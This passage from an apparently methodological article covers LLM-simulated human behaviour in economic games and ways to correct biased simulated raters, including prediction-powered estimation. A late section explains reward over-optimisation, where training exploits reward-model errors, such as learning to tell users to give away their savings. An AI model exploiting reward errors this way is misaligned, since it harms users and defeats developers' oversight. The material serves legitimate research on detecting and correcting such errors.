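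They fitted these players to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including the dictator. For each role, they chose the mixture of players whose combined choices came closest to the distribution of human choices. Simulated players' choices often vary too little. Without traits, for example, GPT-4.1 chose the same one or two amounts most of the time. A mixture addresses this because it can include some players who keep everything and others who share.

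Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were together enough to match people closely in most roles. Neither altruism nor fairness is among these traits, which is odd because the roles include the dictator. Fairness was the best single trait for the dictator game alone, but Jackson and colleagues warn against taking the trait labels literally. A trait may just be a convenient way to move the model's choices up and down.

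A close match to one game is also less impressive than it sounds. Three traits give 125 players to mix, and the researchers chose a new mixture for each role after seeing how people had played it. A developer wouldn't know which mixture to use for a game that nobody has played.

The researchers' test on held-out games is more convincing. They took people who had played at least five roles, fitted one set of traits to all but one of each person's choices, and used those traits to predict the remaining choice. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Using a random person's choice as the prediction gave 1.43 times the machine-learning model's error, and guessing at random gave 1.73 times. Fitted traits therefore carry over to some extent between games with different rules.

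Fitting traits to people requires several decisions from each person, and it doesn't work for everyone. For 448 of 1,734 people, no set of traits matched their choices to within 10% of the scale. Most of the data came from classrooms, and many of the players were not paid, so a developer would need to check the fitted traits against people who had money at stake. Nobody has yet shown that a model with fitted traits also rates advice as those people would.

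### How many human observations a model is worth

Before correcting a model, a developer may want to know whether it is worth using at all. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring its value in human data. They compare the language model with an ordinary statistical method that starts with no knowledge and learns from $N$ human observations. The model's equivalent sample size is the smallest number at which the statistical method does at least as well:

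$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N \le e_{\text{LLM}}\}$$

Here $e_N$ is the method's average error after $N$ observations and $e_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's.

In data from a long-running American household survey, a statistical method needed about 20 observations to predict people's hourly wages as well as language models did, and about 600 to predict who owned a home as well. These numbers also depend on the method, since a better one needs less data to match the language models.

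GPT-4's dictator-game forecasts do very badly by this measure. Take the simplest possible method, which predicts average giving in a new game from the average of $N$ earlier ones. Average giving in Capraro and colleagues' standard games varies by about 9 points, so the method's typical error is

$$9\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}}$$

A forecast based on one earlier game has a typical error of about 13 points. GPT-4's typical error was about 20 points, or 16 after subtracting its average overestimate, so a developer who knew only the result of one randomly chosen dictator experiment could have made better forecasts. GPT-4's forecasts were therefore rated as worth one game, the lowest value the measure allows.

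A developer can use the measure to decide when to collect human data, but it doesn't correct any errors. It applies only to the task and population the data came from. Someone who applied the figure of 600 for home ownership to wages would badly misjudge the same models' forecasts.

### Removing the bias with a small human sample

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers can't rule out systematic error by checking a model against people in one setting and then trusting it in a similar one, as many do. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but using its labels in a regression biased the result by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

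Prediction-powered estimation offers a guarantee by using both human answers and model predictions. A small sample of $n$ people answer a question, and the model predicts their answers as well as those of a much larger sample of $N$ other people. The estimate of the average human answer is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{F}_n - \bar{F}_N\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human answer, $\bar{F}_n$ is the average prediction for the same people, and $\bar{F}_N$ is the average prediction for the larger sample. $\lambda$ is the weight on the predictions.

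In an invented example, 100 dictators give 28% on average. From their age, income and so on, a model predicts that they will give 41%. It predicts 43% for 10,000 other people from the same population. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is

$$28 - (41 - 43) = 30\%$$

The model's predictions for the people who played are 13 points too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the average predictions for the players and for the population. If every prediction were 12 points higher, both averages would rise by 12 and the estimate would still be 30%. The 100 players appear slightly less generous than the population, so the estimate moves up from 28% to 30%.

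If the model made the same prediction for everyone, the difference would be zero and the estimate would just be the human average. The predictions help only if they distinguish generous people from selfish ones. When the larger sample is very large and $\lambda$ has its best value, the result is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

people without any predictions, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and actual answers.

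| Correlation between predictions and answers | Number of people that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The gains so far have been near the top of this table. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions was at most as useful as collecting 1,275 more human decisions. In two large surveys, adding predictions to 100 human answers was at most as useful as collecting 14 more answers.

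The value of $\lambda$ matters too. If people's gifts typically differ from the average by 25 points, the mean of 100 gifts has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the predictions vary as much as the gifts but are uncorrelated with them, setting $\lambda$ to 1 would raise the standard error to about 3.5 points. The best value is then 0, which ignores the predictions. With equal variation and a correlation of 0.5, the best value is about 0.5, and the estimate in the example becomes 29%.

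GPT-4's forecasts for the standard dictator games were almost unrelated to actual giving, so using them in prediction-powered estimation would correct their overestimation of giving but add almost no precision.

A developer could use the same method to compare two treatments. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive versions of it for randomised experiments in which the model predicts everyone's answers but only some people's actual answers are available. Their estimates of the average effect are unbiased even in small samples, meaning that they are correct on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate can still be well off.

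The method relies on the human sample resembling the population of interest. If the 100 dictators are American students, the corrected estimate describes American students, even if the model also makes predictions about many Norwegians. Statisticians can reweight a sample to correct for too many students, but they can't make it represent Norwegians if it contains none. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether the predictions are still needed once there are enough human answers to measure the bias reliably.

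### Correcting a reward model

For simulated raters, the average to correct is the share of judgements that favour an option. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations a simulated rater compares advice to split some money evenly with advice to keep it all, and prefers the even split in 80% of them. People judge 200 of these conversations and prefer the even split in 60%, while the simulated rater prefers it in 78% of the same 200. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected share is 60 − (78 − 80) = 62%. The correction lowers the even split's reward advantage from 1.39 to 0.49.

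This corrects the average over all the conversations, but like a single correction for two countries, it can be wrong for particular kinds of conversation. The simulated rater's 18-point overstatement of support could be an average of 30 points when the user would give up a lot by sharing and 6 points when the user would give up little.

Hullman and colleagues describe a variant that could help, in which a statistical model predicts the size of the error from the features of each case. The model could learn to subtract 30 points in one kind of conversation and 6 in the other. But this requires someone to suspect that the cost to the user affects the error, and people to judge enough conversations of each kind.

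### Training that seeks out the remaining errors

The remaining errors matter more once a system trains on the corrected rewards, because it learns to produce the answers that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates.

One of the methods Dubois and colleagues tested generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error averages zero over all the answers, so a check on a random sample would show no bias. But the highest-scoring answer scores about 3.6 on average, and about 0.7 of that is error.

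The chosen answer in this example is still much better than a typical one, with a true quality of about 2.9. The result is worse if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors, because the search will find them. Suppose a reward model handles ordinary advice about money well but greatly overrates telling users to give away their savings. The mistake would barely affect the model's average error over ordinary conversations, because hardly any contain such advice, but a system in training could soon learn to give that advice.

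Collecting new human ratings of the answers the system gives after training helps prevent over-optimisation, because people then see the advice that the reward model overrated. Training on human ratings isn't enough by itself, since over-optimisation also occurred when Dubois and colleagues did this.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the same difficulty in designing rules for groups. Simulated players imitate people who played under the old rules, but the designer needs to know how people would behave under the new ones. In one project, researchers started with a random rule for dividing the common fund and recorded how people played and voted. They fitted simulated players to these records, used them to design a better rule, and tested that rule on new people to begin the next round. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed.

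A developer could correct a simulated rater in the same way, with a fresh human sample after each stage of training. Seven rounds of 200 judgements would cost only about $1,400 at a dollar per judgement. Doing this in each of the 60 countries in Almås and colleagues' fairness experiment would cost $84,000, and the developer would need to repeat it for each kind of decision in which the rater's errors differ.
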